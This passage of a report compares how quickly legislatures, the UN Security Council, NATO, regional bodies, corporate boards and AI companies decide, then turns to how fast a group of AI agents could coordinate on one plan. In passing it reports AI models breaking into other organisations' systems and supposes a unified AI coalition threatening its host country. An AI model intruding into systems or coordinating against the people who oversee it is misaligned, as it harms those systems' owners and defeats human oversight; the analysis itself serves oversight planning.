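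The EU's work on its AI Act is closer to what a legislature might face with a disputed threat from AI. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. More than four of the Parliament's committees gave opinions on it, in addition to the committees in charge. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the negotiators had to write rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's draft had not covered. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the law came into force on 1 August 2024, more than 39 months after the proposal.

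Most duties were to apply later still. Those for many high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package came into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months after it was proposed and six days before the deadline. It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned AI apps that create fake nude images of real people.

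The amendment took about a fifth as long as the original law. Its text was much shorter, and it changed a framework that already existed. It also had a firm deadline. If legislators had missed it, the duties would have applied whether or not the standards were ready, which many governments and companies did not want. The original Act had no such deadline, because the default was to carry on without the Act.

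The Omnibus shows that EU institutions can legislate on AI in months when they broadly agree. But it mostly postponed duties, and the first high-risk duties will now apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

### Are hurried laws worse?

The Constitution Committee asked this question in 2009 and found very little research on it. Several witnesses said that rushed laws were usually bad, but when the committee pressed the Law Society's representative for examples that had proved redundant or unworkable, he could name only the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. MPs passed that law in one day after a series of attacks, and poor drafting led to many court cases. But the Lords gave it normal scrutiny, so haste in the Commons can't fully explain the law's problems.

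Some laws passed in a crisis have later gone unused or been misapplied. After the Omagh bombing of August 1998, Parliament took two days to pass a law that let courts hear a senior police officer's opinion that a defendant belonged to a banned organisation. More than ten years later, the chief prosecutor for England and Wales could find no case in which anyone had used that provision. Ministers had also added a long-planned conspiracy offence to the bill, though it was not urgent. In 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 prosecutions under the Coronavirus Act and found that all of them had been brought incorrectly.

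None of this is a fair comparison, because nobody has matched hurried laws with similar laws that took longer, and emergencies may produce harder problems as well as shorter debates. The evidence that haste limits scrutiny is stronger. During the steel debate, one MP told the Commons that he had had ten minutes to read the bill.

People often reply that a legislature can act now and fix its mistakes later. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The committee recommended that fast-track laws normally include one and be reviewed within a year if possible, and within two years at most. In the EU, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) found clauses on review, evaluation, monitoring or reporting in about three quarters of laws adopted between January 2022 and September 2024.

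British banking law shows how a legislature can revisit a law it passed in a hurry. In February 2008 Parliament took three days to pass temporary powers to nationalise failing banks. Those powers were due to expire a year later, so the government had to introduce a permanent replacement, which spent almost three months in the House of Lords alone.

Sunset clauses have worked less well in anti-terrorism law. Parliament passed a "temporary" act in 1974 after bombings in Guildford and Birmingham, renewed it in one form or another for about 25 years, and then moved many of its powers into permanent law. The expiry date of another emergency law, from 2001, helped create a second rush in 2005, when Parliament had 17 days to pass a replacement. A sunset clause forces legislators to decide again, but they may still lack the time or information to decide well. The American authorisation of force has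 no expiry date, and presidents have used it against groups that did not exist in 2001.

The steel law has no sunset clause either. Members of the Lords proposed four safeguards, including an expiry date and reports every six months, but Ghazi's *Anything but Ironclad* notes that they put none to a vote after a minister promised regular updates and a later debate. The promises were not legally binding. The powers were still in force in June 2026, when MPs considered repealing them as part of a new bill to nationalise steel companies (Valerie Vaz MP, *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*). The new bill did include a sunset clause, and the Lords amended it so that ministers could extend the powers by only two years at a time.

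## How long the Security Council, alliances and regional organisations take

A government with a reliable majority can get an emergency law through its legislature in a day, then order its own officials or soldiers to carry it out. International bodies can rarely do either, because their members are governments that can refuse to agree, and most of these bodies have no forces of their own. They have to get a crisis onto the agenda, agree on a response, find members willing to contribute troops, and deploy them. Any of these steps can take months.

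### Reaching the Security Council's agenda

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. Five of them (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent and can veto its decisions, while the other ten serve two-year terms. The Council must discuss a conflict in a formal meeting before it can impose an arms embargo or send peacekeepers. Any nine votes are enough to put a conflict on the agenda, and the permanent members cannot veto this step. Any UN member state or the Secretary-General can ask for a meeting, and the Council's president should then call one within 14 days.

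In practice the wait is usually much longer. *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) covers 276 episodes of civil conflict from 1990 to the end of 2016. It measures the time from when fighting reached at least 25 deaths a year to the Council's first formal meeting on the conflict. Just under 30% of the episodes reached the agenda, and the average wait was just over three years. The Council took up Libya six days after rebels captured Benghazi in February 2011, but waited more than ten years to take up the war in Uganda and about twenty for the war between northern and southern Sudan.

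Binder and Golub calculated the average as though every conflict still waiting on 1 January 2017 had reached the agenda that day, which makes the wait look shorter than it was. However, 25 deaths a year is a low threshold, and few people would expect the Council to meet over every conflict that passes it, so the Council had little reason to act during some of the three years.

To find out what makes the Council faster or slower, the researchers used survival analysis, a method used in medicine to study how long patients live after treatment. Many conflicts end without reaching the agenda or are still going when the study ends, so nobody knows how long they would have waited. Leaving them out would make the Council look faster than it is. Survival analysis includes each conflict for as long as it was waiting. It estimates the hazard, here the chance that a conflict still off the agenda will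 get onto it in the next short period. A hazard ratio is the hazard for one kind of conflict divided by the hazard for another.

Suppose a conflict has a 2% chance of reaching the agenda in any given month. Its chance of reaching it within five years is about 70%. A hazard ratio of 0.2 would cut the monthly chance to 0.4% and the five-year chance to 21%. A low hazard therefore means longer waits for some conflicts and no discussion for many others.

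| Circumstance | Change in the hazard of reaching the agenda |
|---|---|
| A permanent member borders the country at war | down 80% |
| Two or more permanent members are its allies | down about 70% |
| Permanent members supply it with more arms* | down 89% |
| Four or more elected members are its allies | up 214% |
| Elected members are more divided* | down about 35% |
| More civilians die* | up about 67% |

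*For an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity typically varies. For civilian deaths this is 212.

Permanent members' interests slow the Council down even though these members have no veto over the agenda. Binder and Golub's results suggest that permanent members with a stake in a conflict prefer to keep the UN out of their spheres of influence, though the two had also considered that such members might want the UN to share the burden. Elected members allied with the country at war behave differently from permanent members, but elected members that border it also seem to slow the Council down.

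Divided preferences, measured by how far apart members' voting records were in the UN General Assembly, also slowed the Council. Division among the permanent five did so mainly in the first weeks or months of a conflict. Division among the ten elected members kept slowing it after that, perhaps because a resolution needs nine votes, so its supporters have to win over several elected members.

A later study, Kroeker's Oxford doctoral thesis *Where do Peacekeepers go?* (2023), casts some doubt on these results. It found no significant link between Council members' interests and how likely a conflict was to get a first formal discussion, and that the Council was less likely to discuss wars in militarily strong countries. Unlike Binder and Golub's models, Kroeker's did not account for division among members, but she thought they should still have reproduced some of the earlier findings. Both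 studies depend on fewer than a hundred conflicts that reached the agenda, so the exact percentages in the table are less reliable than their direction.

### From the agenda to a decision

Once a conflict is on the agenda, the veto applies to any decision about it. Kroeker timed this stage for ten conflicts, from the Council's first formal discussion to its authorisation of a peace operation by the UN or someone else. The times ranged from less than a month for the disputed Sudanese region of Abyei to about eight years for Burundi. The average was 25.5 months, but Burundi and the Central African Republic raised it considerably, and the median was about 11 months.

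Those ten conflicts all eventually received an operation, but 20 of the 42 that reached the agenda after the Cold War had not. The figures therefore leave out cases in which the Council discussed a conflict but never sent anyone. Some of the delay is also reasonable, since members may hold back peacekeepers until there is a ceasefire for them to monitor.

Kroeker's own explanation is that genuine argument takes longer than bargaining between fixed positions, but the evidence for this is mixed. Authorisation took longer where Council members and outside speakers spoke about equally often, but harder conflicts might cause both more debate and more delay. In Guinea-Bissau and Ivory Coast, the Council authorised operations after about six weeks without any substantive speeches in formal public meetings, presumably because members had settled those cases in private.

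### Finding troops and moving them

The UN has no army, so its officials have to ask governments whether they would send troops for an authorised mission. Each government gets any approval its own law requires, then usually signs an agreement with the UN on equipment and money, prepares its soldiers and arranges transport.

Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman (2021), in *Only as fast as its troop contributors*, timed troop deployments to 28 UN missions that began between 1991 and 2015. They divided the troops into units of 100 and counted the months from the Council's authorisation to each unit's arrival. The median unit took one month to reach Somalia, the fastest case, and more than a year to reach the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the slowest. Across all missions, most units arrived within a year, but a sizeable minority took longer.

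These figures leave out troops that governments promised but never sent, and the few units that arrived more than three years late. They also leave out soldiers who were already in the country with another mission and transferred to the new one, which is the quickest way to staff a mission.

Three characteristics of the contributing country made a clear difference:

- **Reimbursement.** The UN pays every government the same amount for each soldier, $1,428 a month at the time of the study. That is worth more to a government that spends little on its troops. Lowering military spending per soldier by one standard deviation raised the chance of deployment at any given time by 20%. Pakistan spent about a tenth as much per soldier as South Africa and deployed about twice as fast.
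- **Refugees.** A country that had taken in refugees from the conflict was 65% more likely to deploy at any given time. The number of refugees made no difference, so the cause may be something else about these countries, such as a general willingness to help.
- **Parliamentary approval.** Where parliament had to approve the deployment, the chance fell by about 26%, which lengthened the median wait from four months to six.

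Deployment times can differ widely even between similar countries such as Norway and Sweden. Norway's government can send troops abroad by itself, and its units took four months on average. Sweden's parliament must approve most deployments, and Swedish units took over a year. This gap of at least eight months is far larger than the estimated two months that parliaments add, so something else must also have slowed Sweden down.

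Military strength sped up deployment only in a mission's early months. Governments with bigger defence budgets can use their own aircraft and supplies, but they were not reliably faster over the whole deployment. Missions also deployed more slowly in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, despite repeated efforts to speed them up. Lundgren and colleagues suggest that contributors' incentives may have outweighed improvements in UN procedure. They recommend that the UN adjust what it pays, because it has little influence over national parliaments.

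### Regional organisations and informal trust

Regional organisations run peace operations too. Hardt (2013), in *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer*, compared four of them across 70 operations between 1991 and 2009. She measured the time from a formal request, either from the host country or in a Security Council resolution, to the start of the operation on the ground. She also asked 50 ambassadors in interviews how often they talked to one another outside meetings.

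| Organisation | Average months from request to start | Informal contacts per week | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | 3.84 | 6.60 | two a month |
| Organization of American States (OAS) | 4.28 | 6.20 | two a month |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | 4.49 | 6.22 | one a week |
| European Union | 6.17 | 5.38 | at least two a week |

The EU had the most money of the four organisations but was the slowest. Hardt attributes this to its ambassadors meeting so often in formal sessions that they had little time or desire to socialise afterwards. At the other three, ambassadors could call friends late in the evening and find out privately how far another government would really compromise. About 91% of those she interviewed said friendships mattered significantly to their decisions, and 85% said their most important negotiations took place informally.

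One of her examples is the EU's mission against piracy off Somalia. Cyprus blocked the plan because it involved cooperation with NATO, to which Turkey belongs. The Cypriot representative and a friend from an eastern European country worked out a version that used only EU equipment, and the mission went ahead. Cyprus could still veto the plan, but the friendship helped the others find a proposal it could accept.

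Trust probably does save time, but the comparison can't show how much. It covers only four organisations, and they differ in many ways besides friendliness. The gap between the EU and the others was significant only at the 0.08 level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. Global Observatory's *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times*, a review of Hardt's later book, points out that she did not allow for differences between the operations. Governments are likely to think harder about sending combat troops than about sending a few civilian advisers. Her interval also ends when an operation starts, so it includes time for recruitment and transport, which friendships between ambassadors may not affect.

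According to the review, the book counts 61 operations, while the article counts 70 over the same years. The book may have used a stricter definition of an operation. The difference has little effect on the result, because the book's averages of 3.8 months for the African Union and 6 months for the EU are almost the same as the article's.

These organisations look much faster than the Security Council mainly because Hardt measured from a later point, the formal request for an operation. By then, the crisis has attention and at least one government or the Council wants action. Her four to six months therefore exclude the stage in which most civil conflicts stall at the UN.

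### How NATO agrees

NATO decides everything by consensus, so each of its 32 members can block a decision. The Atlantic Council's *NATO decision-making* (2024) says that consensus has become a core part of how NATO works, although the founding treaty does not mention it. Members have kept the rule as the alliance has grown from 12 countries.

Consensus is less demanding than it sounds, because NATO takes no formal votes and a government can consent by saying nothing. The Congressional Research Service (2003) gives the example of Greece, which was very uncomfortable about going to war over Kosovo in 1999 but knew that its allies wanted to act and chose not to object.

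The silence procedure applies the same idea in writing. The Secretary General or a committee chair circulates a draft with a deadline. The draft becomes a decision unless an ally objects in writing by then, in which case it normally goes back for more negotiation. Every ally keeps its veto, but an undecided government no longer delays the others by staying silent.

### September 2001: a declaration and a force

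Article 5 of NATO's treaty treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all. The allies invoked it for the first time the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Buckley (2006), who was then NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Defence Planning and Operations, describes how they did it so quickly.

On the evening of the attacks, Buckley and two colleagues wrote a short statement without being asked. NATO had hardly discussed terrorism before, but they borrowed language that the allies had agreed in 1999. Nobody had yet established who was responsible, so the statement said that Article 5 would apply if the attack had been directed from abroad. Buckley gave the text to the Secretary General, Lord Robertson, at about 7:30 the next morning, and Washington approved it before the allies' ambassadors met a few hours later.

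Almost all the ambassadors were ready to agree. A few wanted assurance that each government would still decide for itself what to do, and that NATO would take no joint military action without a further decision. The alliance's legal adviser confirmed both points in a memorandum. The allies approved the statement that evening, less than 16 hours after it left Buckley's office, with its wording barely changed.

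The allies could agree in a day partly because of assurances that the declaration did not oblige any of them to send anything.

| Date in 2001 | What happened | Days after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Allies invoke Article 5 conditionally | 1 |
| 2 October | Allies confirm that the attack came from abroad | 21 |
| 4 October | Allies agree on eight measures | 23 |
| 9 October | NATO radar aircraft begin flying over the United States | 28 |

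The allies dropped the condition after American officials briefed them on the US investigation (RFE/RL, 2001). Two days later, Robertson announced eight measures that the United States had requested, including more intelligence sharing (*Statement to the Press*, 2001). Five aircraft started work within five days of that decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Operation EAGLE ASSIST*. NATO also sent a naval force to the eastern Mediterranean.

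Most of the four weeks passed while the United States investigated the attacks and decided what it wanted from its allies. The consensus rule and logistics explain little of that time, because the allies agreed to each proposal put to them and the aircraft already belonged to NATO. The United States preferred to choose its partners for each mission, and it could act without waiting for the alliance. The American and British strikes on Afghanistan began on 7 October outside NATO's command.

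### September 2025: drones over Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down that night under standing air defence arrangements, which needed no new decision from the allies. The allies met on 10 September after Poland asked for consultations under Article 4, which any member can request when it feels threatened. On 12 September NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defence along its eastern border.

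NATO therefore had some forces in place before the allies consulted, and a new operation two days later. In 2001 it had taken 23 days to agree on practical measures. There was less to settle in 2025, since the allies could tell where the drones had come from without a long investigation and already had aircraft and commanders in the region. They were also agreeing to defend their own airspace rather than to join a war. As in 2001, the extra forces came after the announcement, in this case over the following days and weeks.

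### What causes the delay

Most of the delay at the Security Council comes before the Council agrees to act. Conflicts take years to reach the agenda, if they reach it at all, and in Kroeker's cases the median time to an authorisation was another 11 months. Troops then usually arrive within a year. These figures come from different sets of conflicts, so adding them up would be misleading, but they are clear enough to show where most of the delay falls. Exempting every peacekeeping contribution from parliamentary approval would save about two months near the end of the process, and the earlier stages often last much longer.

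The waiting is also hard to classify as a delay in detection, acceptance or decision. Council members generally know that a war is going on, and they may accept that it is dangerous but still not want the Council to deal with it.

Voting rules alone can't explain such long delays, because the same rules have produced very different speeds. The Security Council needs nine votes to add an item to its agenda, and it added Libya in six days but left Sudan's war off for two decades. In 2001 each of NATO's nineteen members had a veto, yet they agreed in a day. These cases differed in how far the members' interests diverged. The rules still matter, because they determine whose objections count. The prospect of a permanent member's veto can also affect the agenda, since other governments have less reason to push for a discussion they expect to achieve nothing.

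Once members agree, logistics become the main constraint, especially for an organisation that has to borrow its troops. NATO took five days to deploy radar aircraft it already owned, while the UN has taken from a month to more than a year to deploy borrowed troops.

A threat from AI systems could cause the same conflicts of interest. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, both permanent members of the Council. If either government saw the systems as its own strategic asset, it would have a reason to keep the matter away from the UN, much as permanent members seem to do with wars near their borders. If a unified AI coalition also threatened its host country, governments might come together, as they did after the attacks of 2001. But they would first have to accept that they shared the danger, whereas in 2001 it was obvious that an attack had taken place.

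## How quickly corporate boards and AI companies decide

A threat from AI systems may well appear first inside the company that built them, as it did in the testing incidents of 2026. The company's board of directors, often about ten people, and the executives it appoints can act without waiting for a parliament or an ally. A board can dismiss a chief executive in one meeting, though making the dismissal last can be harder.

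### How a board decides

Most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under Delaware law, a board normally acts by majority vote at a meeting with a quorum, the minimum number of directors who must attend. The quorum is a majority of the directors unless the company's own rules set a different number. On a board of nine, five directors make a quorum, and three of those five can pass a motion.

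Boards hold regular meetings on a set calendar. For a special meeting, the company's bylaws usually require a day or two of notice, though directors can waive it, and they can attend by phone or video. A board can also act without meeting if every director consents in writing, and an email is enough. Written consent is quick for routine business but doesn't work when directors disagree, because any one of them can block the decision.

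Boards hand some of their work to committees of directors and most daily decisions to the chief executive. The chief executive has pre-delegated authority, meaning permission to make these decisions without asking the board each time.

Boards of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, met about eight times a year on average in the early 2020s, according to the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart. If those meetings were evenly spaced, a problem that arose at a random moment would wait an average of about 23 days for the next one. A board could meet sooner if someone thought the problem was urgent enough for a special meeting.

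Boards can decide very quickly when they recognise a threat and have a response ready. Elon Musk's offer to buy Twitter became public on 14 April 2022. The next day, Twitter's board adopted a "poison pill", which would let other shareholders buy shares at a discount if anyone acquired 15% of the company without the board's approval. Corporate lawyers know this defence well, and it needs no shareholder vote. It gave the board time to bargain, and on 25 April the board agreed to sell to Musk.

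Dismissing a chief executive often takes longer. In the cases below, the time is measured from when the scandal became public or, for Boeing, from the second of two fatal crashes.

| Company | Event | Chief executive's departure announced | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | 18 September 2015: US regulators allege emissions cheating | 23 September 2015 | 5 |
| Equifax | 7 September 2017: company discloses a huge data breach | 26 September 2017 | 19 |
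| Wells Fargo | 8 September 2016: regulators fine the bank over fake accounts | 12 October 2016 | 34 |
| Boeing | 10 March 2019: second 737 MAX crash | 23 December 2019 | 288 |

All four of these cases are famous and ended with a departure, so they can't show how long boards usually take. Their timelines also start late, since Equifax had already found its breach on 29 July and American regulators had already been questioning Volkswagen for more than a year.

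There is more systematic research on how often boards act than on how many days they need. Vafeas (1999), in *Board Meeting Frequency and Firm Performance*, studied 307 companies and found that boards met more often after share prices fell, and that operating performance improved after years with unusually many meetings. Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, examined why boards dismiss only about 2% of chief executives a year. His model fits that rate only if the average board behaves as though replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million, and he attributes most of this apparent cost to entrenchment rather than to real losses. If he is right, boards hesitate mainly because directors are reluctant to act, which shorter notice periods would do little to change.

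### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI, including its profit-making arm. Investors had no vote on the board, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. The board's six members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

On Friday 17 November, around noon in California, the board told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Four directors, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, had made the decision. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

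Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Talks failed on Sunday 19 November, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team.

By the end of Monday 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday 21 November, about four and a half days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced a deal to bring Altman back under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman to stay on the board.

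Sutskever later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the single meeting on the Friday. Toner has said that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and they kept it until they agreed to give way. No court, regulator or shareholder vote overruled them. But they could not make the staff stay. Microsoft had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff had a credible place to go. Many employees also expected to profit from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. As with depositors in the bank runs earlier that year, each employee had more reason to leave if the others were leaving.

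The board made its decision by Friday noon but never finished carrying it out, because the staff and Microsoft could each make the result unworkable. A list of veto players that included only people with votes would therefore have omitted both.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the directors acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary criticises the directors for acting on a compressed timetable, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and says they did not foresee how much they would destabilise the company.

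A slower process might have won more support or given Altman time to organise his defence, and one case isn't enough to tell which. A board that stopped a dangerous model and published its evidence might persuade employees more easily than this board, which explained so little. But if the halt threatened the value of employees' shares, it would probably meet some of the same resistance.

### Who can stop a training run or a release

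Since 2023 the leading AI companies have written down more about who makes safety decisions. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee on safety and security oversees the process. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that this committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it.

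Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make decisions on training and deployment. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the board. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, internal councils approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold.

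These arrangements work best before a release. If the responsible people can't agree, the model stays inside the company by default, so a slow decision costs the company money but doesn't expose the public to the model. But a training run or test that is already under way continues by default. If something is going wrong and the committee needs a week to meet, the problem continues for another week.

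Someone on duty therefore needs the authority to stop a run, as OpenAI's responders now have for the most severe alerts. But that authority doesn't help if the people who hold it don't accept the warning. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings from people inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

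### The request to pause cryptography research

The US government can also ask a company to stop. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, did so in the autumn of 2026. Private talks had begun that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

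The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the request came some weeks before the New York Times revealed it on 3 December.

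On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The agency told operators of national security systems to switch immediately to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics. Eight technology companies backed the call the same day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat (Constantin, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, 2026).

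The two companies responded publicly on 5 December in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). They did not announce a pause. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing the work would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

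A request like this has advantages over a law. One agency can make it to a few companies without a bill, a hearing or a vote, and can keep it secret while the weaknesses remain unfixed. Hostile governments would have learned where to look for those weaknesses from a public debate in Congress.

But it isn't clear that the request worked, because VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how long the response took. If the talks began before summer ended in late September, at least ten weeks passed before the public warning, though even the companies had expected the NSA to wait longer. Replacing the vulnerable encryption will take longer still. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own switch forward by years, but it will still run into the first half of 2027.

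The government may have more leverage than the word "request" implies. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. A company that wants approval for its next model has a reason to cooperate. But when the pressure is secret, companies have no published standard to meet and the public cannot check the result. Such pressure also has little effect on laboratories in other countries, which may be working on the same mathematics.

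### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The companies promised internal safety controls, outside auditors to test them, and board committees to review the auditors' reports.

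Congress was moving much more slowly. On the day of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November election. By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

The Accord avoided those obstacles because only its signatories had to agree to it, and it required little of them. Basu describes a deliberately light one-page text that left the companies to police themselves. It set no dates; those came 65 days later, on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force.

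| Commitment | Deadline | Days after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | 93 |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | 93 |
| Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | 93 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | 124 |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | 31 January 2027 | 124 |

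Even the later deadline falls about four months after the signing, while the EU's AI Act took more than 39 months from proposal to law. This comparison favors the Accord, because the Act imposes detailed duties on companies whether or not they agree. The last commitment in the table is also softer than the others, since each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

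Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before anyone outside the company had tested any of its controls.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will later turn its steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Unless they do, the commitments are voluntary. A company that lied to investors about having an auditor could face claims under existing law. One that openly missed the deadline would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure, but the Accord would not require it to stop training or releasing models.

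## How quickly a group of AI agents can reach one decision

An agent here is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A company board can decide something within a day, but it spends much of that day reading papers, talking and getting everyone onto a call. AI agents read and write far faster than directors, and they need no notice of a meeting. The time a group of agents needs to settle on one plan depends on how much each has to work out, how often they have to compare conclusions, and what they have to wait for.

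### The parts of AI decision time

Nearly all current agents run on language models, which read and write text in tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Extra chips therefore let a developer run more agents at once, but do much less to speed up a single chain of reasoning.

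A simple formula for the time a group takes is

T = R × (tokens / speed + network delay) + waiting time

R is the number of rounds. In each round, every agent reasons, sends its conclusion to the others and receives theirs. "Tokens" is the number of tokens each agent writes per round, and speed is the number it writes per second. Waiting time is how long the agents wait for things from outside the group, such as a test result or a reply from a person.

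In a hypothetical case, agents need five rounds to reach a decision, and each agent writes 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 words) per round at 200 tokens a second. Each round takes 100 seconds, so all five take a little over eight minutes, not counting any waiting. If messages take a quarter of a second to cross the network each round, they add just over one second to the total.

The formula leaves out the number of agents because they all write at the same time, but the number still affects speed. A round lasts until the slowest agent finishes, unless the group carries on without it. If each agent has a 1% chance of stalling in a given round, a group of 100 has a 63% chance of at least one stall. The amount each agent has to read also grows with the group. If all the agents write to one another, 16 agents send 240 messages a round, and 10,000 agents send about 100 million. At 500 tokens a message,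 each of the 10,000 would receive five million tokens a round, about five times what the leading models can take in at once, so a group that size needs summaries or a chain of command.

### How fast current models are

The hypothetical speed of 200 tokens a second is in the middle of the range for 2026. In its *Comparison of Models*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates speed by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by the total request time, including the pause before the first token.

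| Model | Tokens a second | Five rounds of 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 45 | 37 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 103 | 16 minutes |
| Invented case | 200 | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | about 2 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | under 2 minutes |

The speeds for OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The Ultrafast speed is OpenAI's own figure, from *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), and applies to a service it opened to a few customers in August. Artificial Analysis measured the Kimi speed in May, on chips designed to run models quickly (VentureBeat, *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*, 2026). *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 also has a fast mode, which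 writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price. At that top speed, its 16 minutes would fall to about six and a half.

The time a model takes can depend as much on how much it writes as on how fast it writes. In Artificial Analysis's tests on hard tasks in coding, science and office work, GPT-6 Astra takes 3.1 minutes per task at its lowest effort setting and 19.2 minutes at its highest, although its writing speed is nearly the same. The extra time raises its score from 43 to 57. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort scores 65 and takes 44.1 minutes per task, which at 103 tokens a second comes to more than 270,000 tokens. Agents that put that much work into each of five rounds would need over three and a half hours. A group could reach a decision in two minutes, but it would need to do less reasoning or have unusually fast hardware.

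Those task times leave out any wait for tools or outside information, which faster reasoning can't shorten. In the earlier example of a warning indicator, a second alarm raised the chance of a real threat from 15% to about 77%. An agent can do that calculation instantly, but if the second indicator updates once a day, the agent, like a minister, has to wait for it or decide with only the 15% estimate.

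### Why agreement can take several rounds

When every agent is reliable and every message arrives, the group can reach a decision in one round of messages. Each agent sends its preferred plan to all the others, and they all apply the same rule to the full list, such as picking the plan with the most support.

Reaching one decision gets harder when some agents may be faulty or hostile. Such agents, which computer scientists call Byzantine, might send different messages to different recipients. Suppose a leader sends an order to two followers. The first follower receives "go", but the second tells it that the leader's order was "stop". Either the leader sent two different orders or the second follower is lying, and the first can't tell which. If there are three followers and only one of the four agents is faulty, the followers can compare what they received and go with the majority.

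The general result is that N agents can guarantee exact agreement despite f faulty ones only if

N ≥ 3f + 1

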